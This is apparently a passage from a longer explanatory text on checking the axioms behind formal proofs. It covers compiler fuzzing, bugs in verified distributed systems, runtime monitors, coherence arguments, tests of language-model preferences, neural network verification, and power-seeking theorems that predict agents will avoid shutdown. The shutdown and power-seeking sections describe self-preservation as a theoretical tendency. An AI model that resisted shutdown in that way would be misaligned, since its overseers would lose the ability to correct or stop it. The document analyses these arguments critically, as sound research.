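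For this to work, each program must have only one correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, including the signed overflow that spoiled Bloch's first fix, and Csmith has to avoid them all. The researchers found the most bugs with surprisingly large programs of about 81 kilobytes. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to eleven compiler teams, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs.

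One of the eleven was CompCert, whose developers had proved that much of its translation preserves the meaning of a program. Here the bugs fell into a pattern:

- Six made CompCert silently produce wrong code, and all six were in the front end, the part that first processes the C text, which the proof did not cover. In one of them, a program asks whether −1 is at most a value that can only be 0 or 1. The answer should be yes, but CompCert's code answered no, as if −1 were a very large unsigned number.
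- Two came from the formal model of the PowerPC chip. CompCert put the number −44,432 into a field of an instruction that has only 16 bits and so can't go below −32,768. The formal model had no limit on the field, because its developers assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject numbers that didn't fit. It did.
- A handful of others made the compiler crash.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part of a compiler that rearranges a program to make it faster, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and, by early 2011, could find no more cases where the version then under development produced wrong code. CompCert's main developer had meanwhile extended the proof to some of the front-end code, partly in response to their reports.

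That result covers only the kind of program that Csmith writes, which at the time had no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers. A search tool also becomes less useful as developers fix the bugs it can find, because the remaining bugs are increasingly ones it can't find. If all the compilers made the same mistake, their outputs would agree and the comparison would miss it, although Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

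The pattern is similar in distributed systems, a very different kind of software. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying in agreement even when messages go missing or a computer crashes. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all of which came with machine-checked proofs.

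The researchers read the code and documentation, wrote test cases, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They also built a program that imitates faults that sometimes occur in real networks and disks by duplicating and reordering messages, interrupting writes to disk halfway, and returning spurious errors. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | An example |
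|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and other software | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification (the statement of what to prove) | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
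| Protocols | 0 | None, after more than eight months that included a specific search for them |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code come from false axioms about its surroundings. Chapar's algorithm needs a network that delivers every message exactly once, but Chapar sent its messages over one that can lose or duplicate them. In one test, a client stored a value and then replaced it with a request, and a second client answered the request. Then a duplicate of the message carrying the first value arrived and restored that value. A third client could then read the answer but not the request.

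Another bug, like the one in binary search, came from a machine limit that the proof ignored. To help a server catch up after a crash, Verdi gathers the entries the server has missed, using a function that calls itself once per entry. When the server had missed more than 500,000 entries, the function ran out of the memory reserved for such calls, and the program crashed. The function's code came directly from the proved part. Fonseca and colleagues count this bug in the table's first row because the protocol was correct.

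The bug in IronFleet's specification concerns the other half of validation, which is checking that the property is the one people want. IronFleet's server ignored repeated requests, but when the researchers disabled this by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that the guarantee, as they understood it, did not include ignoring repeats, and they added a comment to the code to say so. Whichever side is right, deliberately breaking an important behaviour is a useful test, because if the proof still succeeds, the property does not require that behaviour.

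Verification tools need checking too. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. The verifier then reported zero errors in one message and the crash in the next. The build tool stopped reading after the first message, so it would have approved any program, even one containing a false assertion. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing that the tools reject false claims.

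For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems in practical use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more features and many more users to report bugs. But people who wanted to find protocol bugs in three verified systems searched for a long time and found none, which is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

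The remaining bugs were in the specification, the connecting code and the auxiliary tools. These typically amount to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what the proofs assume to be correct, which also includes the operating system and the hardware. Testers can therefore concentrate on a small amount of code. The researchers built a set of tests for these parts that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

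### Watching the axioms while the system runs

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports when an axiom stops being true. It checks the system in real use, so nobody has to assume that a test resembled real use. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that a proof about a formal model applies to the real system only as far as the model fits it. A monitor can check that fit for the current run.

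The difficulty is to know what to monitor. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the answer from the formal model itself. Their running example is a water tank with a controller that opens and closes the valves. The tank must never overflow. Suppose it holds 10 litres and the controller makes a new choice at least every 2 seconds. The formal model has three main axioms:

- The controller never drains more than 1 litre per second, and never chooses an inflow that could fill the tank before its next choice. With 9 litres in the tank, the most it may choose is (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5 litres per second.
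- No more than 2 seconds pass between choices.
- The water level changes by exactly the flow multiplied by the time.

The proof uses an invariant, like the proof about binary search. If the level is between 0 and 10 litres when the controller chooses, the largest permitted inflow brings it to exactly 10 after 2 seconds, and an empty tank can't drain any further. So the level is still between 0 and 10 at the next choice.

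Each axiom could be false of the real tank because of a programming error, a slow computer or a leaking valve. A monitor needs to detect when the tank has departed from the formal model, which may happen while the level is still safe. An alarm raised when the level passes 10 litres would be too late, because the tank would already have overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer derive a monitor for departures from the model in four steps.

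1. They start from the proved statement that, from any safe starting level, every run of the formal model stays safe.
2. They ask a different question about the same model. Given two successive readings from the real tank, is there at least one run of the model that leads from the first to the second? If so, the tank has done something that the proof covers.
3. This question is too slow to answer while the tank is filling, because it involves a loop, free choices and a differential equation. A theorem prover simplifies it in advance. It reduces the loop to a single pass, solves the equation, and puts the measured flow and time in place of "some flow" and "some length of time".
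4. The prover discards every condition that it can prove to be always true. What remains is simple arithmetic about the readings, and this is the monitor.

Let x be the earlier level and x⁺ the later one, f the flow in between, t the time that has passed, m the tank's capacity and ε the longest time allowed between choices. The result is:

```
−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
x⁺ = x + f × t
0 ≤ t ≤ ε
x ≥ 0  and  x⁺ ≥ 0
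```

A person could have written these lines after studying the model, but could easily have made a mistake. For example, the model resets its clock to zero at the start of each cycle, so one might carelessly require t = 0 in the monitor, even though the clock has been running since the reset. ModelPlex's derivation of these lines is itself a proof. Mitsch and Platzer show that if the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of successive readings passes the check, the current level is safe.

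They use three monitors, because a single check would catch some problems too late.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks | An example with 9 litres in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | After the controller chooses, before the valves move | Whether the formal model permits the choice | An inflow of 0.8 fails because the limit is 0.5 |
| Prediction monitor | At the same moment | Whether the choice would stay safe if the real flow were off by some stated amount | If the flow can be off by 0.05, an inflow of 0.5 fails because the level could reach 10.1 |
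| Model monitor | At the start of the next cycle | Whether the tank has behaved as the formal model predicts | After 2 seconds at 0.4 the level should be 9.8, so a reading of 9.9 fails |

When the controller monitor or the prediction monitor reports a violation, the system discards the command before it reaches the valves. It instead carries out a fail-safe action that the designers have proved safe in the formal model, such as draining the tank. When the model monitor reports a violation, the water has already behaved unexpectedly and the proof no longer covers this run, so the system again takes the fail-safe action. The tank is still safe at that moment if the last command passed the prediction monitor and the disturbance was within the stated amount. If the model monitor reports violations often, the engineers should revise the formal model.

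Mitsch and Platzer tested the controller and model monitors in a simulated water tank whose controller set the inflow every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller chose an unsafe inflow. The controller monitor caught it, and the system drained some water and then returned to normal. From 12 to 14 seconds, extra water entered at a rate of 0.05. The model monitor detected this at 14 seconds. A check on the controller's commands alone would have missed it, because the controller was working correctly. The disturbance was small enough for the fail-safe action to keep the tank from overflowing.

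A pipe that bursts just after a reading could fill the tank before the next one, and no monitor would detect it in time. The guarantee therefore depends on a new axiom that the real tank never departs from the formal model by more than a known amount. Mitsch and Platzer argue that every method needs some assumption of this kind. Without it, their monitors still detect a departure at the next reading, but the fail-safe action is no longer guaranteed to work. ModelPlex replaces the axiom that the formal model is exactly right with the much weaker one that its errors are bounded. Somebody still has to justify the bound by other means, such as measuring the pipes.

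An exact monitor would also raise constant false alarms, since no real sensor gives a reading of exactly 9.8. To avoid this, the formal model includes limits on sensor error, clock drift and variation in the flow. The monitor then checks whether the readings fit the model for some combination of errors within those limits. A later article, *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state. To handle rounding inside the computer, the monitor stores each number as a pair of limits with the true value between them. It passes a check only if the condition holds across the whole range, so rounding can cause a false alarm but can't hide a violation.

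The 2016 article does not prove that the monitor's formula is translated correctly into machine code. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, a later project that produces verified controller programs from verified formal models. Its developers also built a verified checker for the original safety proofs, so users have to trust less software.

The monitors can be small. Mitsch and Platzer measure their size by counting arithmetic, comparison and logical operations. The controller monitor for the tank has 12 operations, one for a robot that avoids obstacles has 108, and one for a car that obeys changing speed limits has 163. Their software derived all three automatically.

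ModelPlex does not require a proof about the controller's own program, so in principle the controller could be a trained model. The controller monitor would check every command in real use, so it would stop unsafe commands even from a model that behaved well only in tests. But the designers must be able to state the axiom in terms the system can measure. Sensors can measure a tank's level and flow, but no sensor measures whether an email will mislead its reader. There must also be a safe action to fall back on. Draining the tank undoes most of the harm from an hour of bad choices, but no comparable action exists for an email that somebody has already read.

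## Axioms of rational choice, checked against trained models

An agent's preferences also have to be inferred, which one can do by offering it choices and recording what it picks. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published axioms about such choices. People who write about advanced AI often use these axioms as premises. They argue that very capable agents will satisfy the axioms and therefore choose actions by expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Many then conclude that such agents would gather resources and resist shutdown.

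### The four axioms

The axioms are about lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery that gives it probability 1. X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X, and X ~ Y means it is indifferent between them. pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

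| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Preferences don't go round in circles |
| Continuity | If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then Y ~ pX + (1 − p)Z for some p | Anything in the middle is worth the same as some gamble between something better and something worse |
| Independence | X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p above 0 | Mixing the same third thing into both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers |

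The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected U.

The axioms also give a way to calculate utilities. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry. Set U(apple) = 1 and U(cherry) = 0, since the scale is arbitrary. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between a banana and some gamble between an apple and a cherry. If that gamble has a 60% chance of the apple, then U(banana) = 0.6. By independence, the gamble can replace the banana in any lottery, so a 50% chance of a banana and otherwise a cherry is worth the same as a 30% chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry. Every lottery over the three fruits therefore reduces to some chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry, and the agent prefers the lottery with the highest chance of an apple.

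### The money pump

The usual argument that a capable agent would satisfy the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, strongly enough to pay $1 for each swap. After three swaps, it has the fruit it started with and $3 less.

| Trade | The agent now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
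| (Start) | A cherry | $10 |
| Pays $1 to swap the cherry for a banana | A banana | $9 |
| Pays $1 to swap the banana for an apple | An apple | $8 |
| Pays $1 to swap the apple for a cherry | A cherry | $7 |

The agent has its original cherry back and is $3 poorer. After ten trades it has no money left. This is called a money pump, and it works only if somebody offers the trades, the agent judges each one without regard to the others, and the agent cares only about the fruit and money it ends up with. The example also concerns only transitivity.

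LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* lists the main essays in a long dispute about this argument. In one of them, *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley objects that, contrary to common belief, no theorem shows that agents which don't maximise expected utility are liable to end up worse off by their own standards. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem, which people also often cite, is about losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

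Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a piano and a painting. If it is indifferent between them, it should prefer the piano plus $1 to the painting. But many people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent owns the piano and $1, and the trader offers the painting for both. The agent accepts because it has no objection. Then the trader offers the piano, without the dollar, for the painting. If the agent accepts again, it has the piano back but has lost $1.

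However, the agent can avoid this by following a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the piano plus $1, so it now refuses the piano alone. Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming. Suppose the agent turned down A, and the rule now forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would be a problem if the only alternative, C, were worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

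Some critics replied that the theorems obviously exist and that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, which is mostly a dispute about words. A better reply is that an agent with this rule and a good memory may behave as if its preferences were complete. Once it has given up the piano plus $1 for the painting, it acts as though the painting were at least as good. Tests of its behaviour could then fail to detect the gaps in its preferences. The gaps could still matter to a designer, and Thornley hopes to use them to build agents that accept shutdown.

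Completeness also affects the case for the other axioms. Thornley points out that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence all assume complete preferences.

Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that even an agent that satisfies every axiom need not be goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot's motors follow a random number generator. Define U as 1 for each movement the robot makes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for any other movement. The robot maximises U, but nobody would say that it has a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. The same reasoning defends the fruit trader, because if it values the sequence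 of trades itself, it paid $3 for something it wanted.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Training is one possible source of such a force. If training scores agents by how much money they have at the end of the day, policies that trade in circles get low scores and tend to disappear.

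That seems right, but it's a premise about training, and it makes the argument an outline of a selection theorem rather than a consequence of the four axioms. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed agents, and denies only that the theorem shows this. The axioms can't rule anything out unless someone says in advance what counts as an outcome.

### Asking language models to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and counted how often each model chose each outcome.

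They then fitted an empirical model, a formula that predicts further choices from the recorded ones. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted chance that a language model picks x over y is:

```
P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )
```

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that x is chosen 84% of the time. Because every outcome has a single mean, the formula can't represent cyclic preferences. If it correctly predicts choices the researchers left out of the fitting, that is evidence of a consistent ranking.

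The formula's accuracy rose with the size of the language models. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circles directly by sampling sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce circles in 25% of the sets, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles. The largest models produced them in less than 1%.

To test expected utility, the researchers added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome. If $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the lottery should have utility 0.5. The average difference between the fitted and expected utilities was smaller in more capable language models. The same was true for uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as a party winning an election, whose utility should be an average over the candidates who might win.

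These results are good for transitivity and encouraging for expected utility, although the error shrinks without reaching zero, and a proof that assumes exact expected utility requires zero error. They are much weaker evidence about completeness, because a language model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot decline the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness and found that larger language models were more decisive. But an even split between two outcomes could mean that the model is indifferent, that it has a preferential gap, or that it always picks the first option, since the researchers ask in both orders and add up the answers. Adding a dollar to one side would help distinguish these cases.

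### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the rankings held under superficial changes to the questions. They translated the questions, reworded them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little. In every variation, though, the models still chose between two outcomes.

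*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave five language models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied the answer format. The options ran either from "very important" down or from "not at all important" up, and the models had to reply with either a number or the full text. These changes frequently moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

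Opinion surveys are not choices between outcomes, so this does not directly contradict the earlier results. But Khan and colleagues also reexamined *Utility Engineering*. *Utility Engineering* had reported, among other findings, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues report that the paper's high-level findings do not replicate when a language model may also answer that it is indifferent. So at least some of the apparent values depended on forcing the model to state a preference.

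In an August 2026 study, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues described a traveller's or tenant's tastes to six newer language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked what that person would pay. The answers are judgments about somebody else, not the models' own preferences, but software that shops on a person's behalf could rely on such judgments.

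The researchers asked in two ways how much the preferred room's price could rise before the traveller stopped preferring it. One way was to ask for the most the traveller would pay for each room. Suppose the answers are $300 for room X, which costs $200, and $360 for room Y, which costs $240. Then X costs $100 less than the traveller's maximum and Y costs $120 less, so Y's price could rise by $20. The other way was to ask for the price change directly. If both kinds of answer come from one utility function, the direct answer should also average $20.

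Depending on the language model, the two methods gave reliably different averages in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons and reliably favoured different offers in 2% to 13%. Even the best-fitting utility function had typical errors of about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

Another of their tests resembles the money pump. Suppose a model rates moving from offer X to offer Y as worth $20 and moving from Y to Z as worth $15, but moving straight from X to Z as worth only $25. A trader could charge $35 for the two steps, pay $25 for a direct return to X, and keep $10. Between 6% and 69% of such comparisons showed a reliable mismatch, again depending on the model.

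The test assumes that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. That axiom fails for somebody on a tight budget, who may mind spending the last $50 far more than the first. Ford and colleagues also have no human answers for comparison, and people are inconsistent about money too. So their result doesn't show that language models are less consistent than people, but it is evidence against treating the models' answers as readings of one stable utility function.

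### From choices to actions

Even if a language model's forced choices satisfy the axioms, an argument about what it will do also needs the premise that the same preferences guide its actions. Mazeika and colleagues offered some support for this by asking models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but these answers are still stated preferences rather than actions.

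Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They first repeated the forced-choice method on seven language models, using policies and numbers of lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. The consistency replicated, though some of it may reflect only a preference for saving more lives, which is enough to settle many pairs.

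They then asked each language model for essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. They told it that each piece was for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Judges who did not know which version each piece came from compared the results.

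| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea for special effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so it is consistent with no effect. The preferred outcome had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of language model and task. The plea for effort worked in 25 of them, so the language models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

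Harmful outcomes lowered the quality even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the models did not simply ignore the text about the sponsor, even if they had no reason to believe it. The researchers had picked the harmful causes because developers had probably trained against them, which suggests that the effect came from safety training rather than from the fitted utilities.

This test measured writing quality, and a preference might still affect other actions, such as which of two files an agent deletes. But highly consistent forced choices are not enough to show that an agent maximises expected utility in its work. Anyone whose argument needs that axiom has to test it on the kind of action the argument concerns.

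### When staying on is optimal

Other theorems describe what a reward-maximising agent would do, and people cite them as evidence that advanced AI will seek power. The best known come from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

An agent can either shut down, which is an end state, or stay on and reach any one of three other end states. If we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutting down is therefore optimal with probability 1/4, and staying on with probability 3/4. With n other end states instead of three, staying on is optimal with probability n/(n + 1).

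The calculation doesn't need independent draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. The more general theorems use this kind of counting, so "tend to" in the title refers to most ways of assigning rewards and is not a prediction of what any particular agent will do.

Turner and colleagues measure power, roughly, by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over possible rewards. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the power of staying on in the example is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, and the power of shutdown is 1/2. However, an action that leads to a position with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. An appendix gives a counterexample with two actions, one leading to a position with power 3/4 and the other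 to a position with power 2/3.

The proof about shutdown is valid, and its axioms are easy to list.

| Axiom | How it could be false of a trained model |
|---|---|
| The agent picks the action that leads to the highest reward | Training ends before it finds the best policy, or produces an agent that doesn't aim for reward |
| Every way of assigning the rewards is equally likely | Developers choose rewards on purpose and may reward shutdown |
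| Only the end state matters | The agent also cares whether it obeyed an instruction on the way |
| There are three end states on one side and one on the other | Someone who counts five different ways to shut down gets 3/8 instead of 3/4 |

The first axiom has attracted the most attention, and later work weakened it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems to retargetable decision procedures, which are roughly those that a change of setting, such as a new reward function, can redirect from one outcome to another. An agent that chooses among the four end states at random, but favours those with higher rewards, stays on three-quarters of the time, averaged over all 24 ways of assigning the rewards. So does an agent that always picks the end state with the lowest reward. A program that shuts down whatever the rewards are isn't retargetable,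 so the theorems don't apply to it.

This removes the need for a perfect agent, but it doesn't establish that trained models are retargetable in the required way, or that the settings developers use are typical. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states the prediction conditionally: "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", they tend to seek power for most settings of that function. Turner later criticised this premise for the same reason Cohen's critics gave, that training with rewards need not make reward the agent's goal.

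The theorem also does not cover how developers choose among reward functions. If they reward an agent for shutting down on request, and training succeeds, it does not matter that most other reward functions would have favoured staying on. But the theorem gives developers a reason not to expect an agent to shut down on request by default, because a reward function they wrote without considering shutdown may well favour staying on.

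There is a little evidence about trained models' stated preferences for power. Mazeika and colleagues scored their outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and compared the scores with the fitted utilities. The language models moderately favoured non-coercive power, regardless of scale. Larger models tended to be strongly averse to coercive power, though some capable ones still favoured it. A theorem that counted only end states would not have predicted this difference between coercive and non-coercive power, which probably reflects the training data and what the developers rewarded. These are again forced choices, so they don't show what the same models would do with an actual opportunity to gain power.

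## Proving the behaviour from the axioms

Even when every axiom is true, someone still has to prove that the property follows from them. An attempt can fail even when the property is true, because most proofs use only some of the facts about a system to save work. Much of the skill in writing a proof is choosing which facts to keep.

### Invariants and induction

Suppose a robot vacuum leaves its charger with 100 units of charge. Each step uses one unit and moves the robot one metre. If its remaining charge is at least two more than its distance from the charger in metres, it may move in any direction. Otherwise it moves one metre closer to the charger. It recharges fully whenever it reaches the charger. We want to prove that the battery never runs flat away from the charger.

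The proofs about binary search and the water tank used invariants, but the property to be proved here can't itself be the invariant, because some steps don't preserve it. If the robot has 1 unit of charge and 3 metres to go, the battery isn't flat, so the property holds. One step later the robot has no charge and 2 metres to go, so the property fails. The robot can never have 1 unit of charge with 3 metres to go, but the property alone doesn't rule that out.

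A stronger invariant does rule it out: the charge is always at least as large as the distance.

- At the start the charge is 100 and the distance is 0.
- If the charge exceeds the distance by two or more, a step uses one unit and adds at most one metre, so the charge is still at least as large as the distance.
- Otherwise the robot uses one unit to get one metre closer, so both numbers fall by one.
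- At the charger the distance is 0, and filling up only raises the charge.

When the charge is 0, the distance must also be 0, so the robot is at the charger. The stronger statement is easier to prove than the property because each step of the proof can assume more.

Proving an invariant is the simplest kind of induction over time, because the statement is the same at every moment. The statement can also depend on the time, such as "after n steps away from the charger, the robot has 100 − n units of charge left". This is true when n is 0, and each further step uses one unit. After 100 steps the robot would have no charge, and by the invariant it would then be at the charger, so every trip ends within 100 steps.

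For agents that plan ahead, induction often runs backwards from the end, because the best action now depends on what the agent can gain later. Suppose an agent earns one point for each step it stays on and nothing after it shuts down. With no steps left, its future is worth 0 points. If its future is worth n points with n steps left, then with n + 1 steps left it can get 1 + n points by staying on or 0 by shutting down, so it stays on. By induction, it never shuts down early in a run of any length. Holtman also uses induction in his proof about an agent whose reward function people can change.

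### Searching every case

If a formal model has a finite number of states, a program can visit all of them. In a home where the robot is never more than 10 metres from its charger, its state is a charge from 0 to 100 and a distance from 0 to 10, which gives 101 × 11 = 1,111 combinations. The program starts with a full battery at the charger, adds every state the robot could reach in one step, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. If none of these states has a flat battery away from the charger, the property is true of the formal model. Otherwise the program prints the steps that led to the bad state as a counterexample.

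Computer scientists call this model checking, and Dennis and colleagues used it for the rescue robot's beliefs. Nobody has to think of an invariant, because the set of states the program finds is itself an invariant.

The difficulty is that each yes-or-no fact added to the formal model can double the number of states. Adding 30 doors that may be open or closed raises it from 1,111 to about 1.2 trillion. The doors would also produce a counterexample, since a closed door can block the robot's way back to its charger. The proof by invariant relied on the robot always being able to get a metre closer to the charger, which is easy to miss when reading the proof.

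### Bounds through a neural network

Searching every case is rarely possible for a neural network, because its inputs may be thousands of pixels, each with many possible values. But one can calculate bounds on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. A typical network multiplies its inputs by weights that it acquired in training, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and passes them to the next layer, which does the same. A very small one is:

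```
h1 = max(0, 2a − b)
h2 = max(0, a + b)
output = h1 − h2
```

Let a be between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The property to prove is that the output is always above −0.3. The simplest method calculates an interval for each quantity from the intervals before it.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 |
| h2 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
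| Output | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 | 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 |

This shows only that the output is at least −0.4, so the proof fails. The bound combines the lowest h1, which needs a = 0.4, with the highest h2, which needs a = 0.6. No single input gives both, but the intervals don't capture that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs.

We can fix this by keeping the formulas in a and b for as long as possible. Both sums are positive throughout these ranges, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, and the output is (2a − b) − (a + b) = a − 2b. Its lowest value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which proves the property.

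It gets harder when a sum can be positive or negative. If a can go down to 0.1, then 2a − b runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and h1 is sometimes 2a − b and sometimes 0. A verifier can still use the fact that max(0, x) is never less than x. The output is therefore at least a − 2b, which is at least 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. That is better than the −0.9 that intervals would give, but it still isn't exact. Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer:

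- If 2a ≥ b, the output is a − 2b. Since a is at least b/2, this is at least −1.5b, and so at least −0.45.
- If 2a < b, then h1 is 0 and the output is −(a + b). Since a is less than b/2, this is more than −1.5b, and so above −0.45.

The inputs a = 0.15 and b = 0.3 give exactly −0.45. However, a network with 50 undecided sums could need 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. The best verifiers therefore calculate bounds from formulas like a − 2b and split a case only when the bounds are too loose to settle the property.

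### How large a network can people verify?

An annual competition compares these tools on the same problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams took part in 2025 and that the main track had 16 sets of problems. The July 2026 edition had 11 teams with 13 tools, and 24 sets in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or about 94%, by proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

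| Network | Parameters (trained weights) | Property | Proved / refuted / not settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | An invariant holds throughout a bounded set of states | 6 / 6 / 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the same label | 418 / 662 / 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 / 0 / 77 |
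| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the pixels | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| VGG16, a photo classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 | 18 / 0 / 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how difficult a proof is. VGG16 has about two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner failed to settle 77 of the 200 transformer problems. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more kinds of operations that are hard to bound with straight lines. The people who proposed the transformer problems had also removed those that a simple method could prove. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves far fewer possibilities to cover than if every pixel could change.

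One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this is weak evidence that it is better than the winner. The proposers of these problems had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose verifiers that report false proofs. On other problem sets, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample.

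Most of these properties are local. A proof that the label stays the same near one photo doesn't show that the label is correct, and it doesn't apply to other photos. The certificates for control systems are an exception. The network marks some states as safe, and the proof has to show that marked states violate no constraint and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. This is the same kind of invariant as the one for the robot's charge, but found by training. It covers only 2 to 6 quantities, though. The network that the tools verify also includes the formal model of the controlled system, so somebody has to check that model against the real system.

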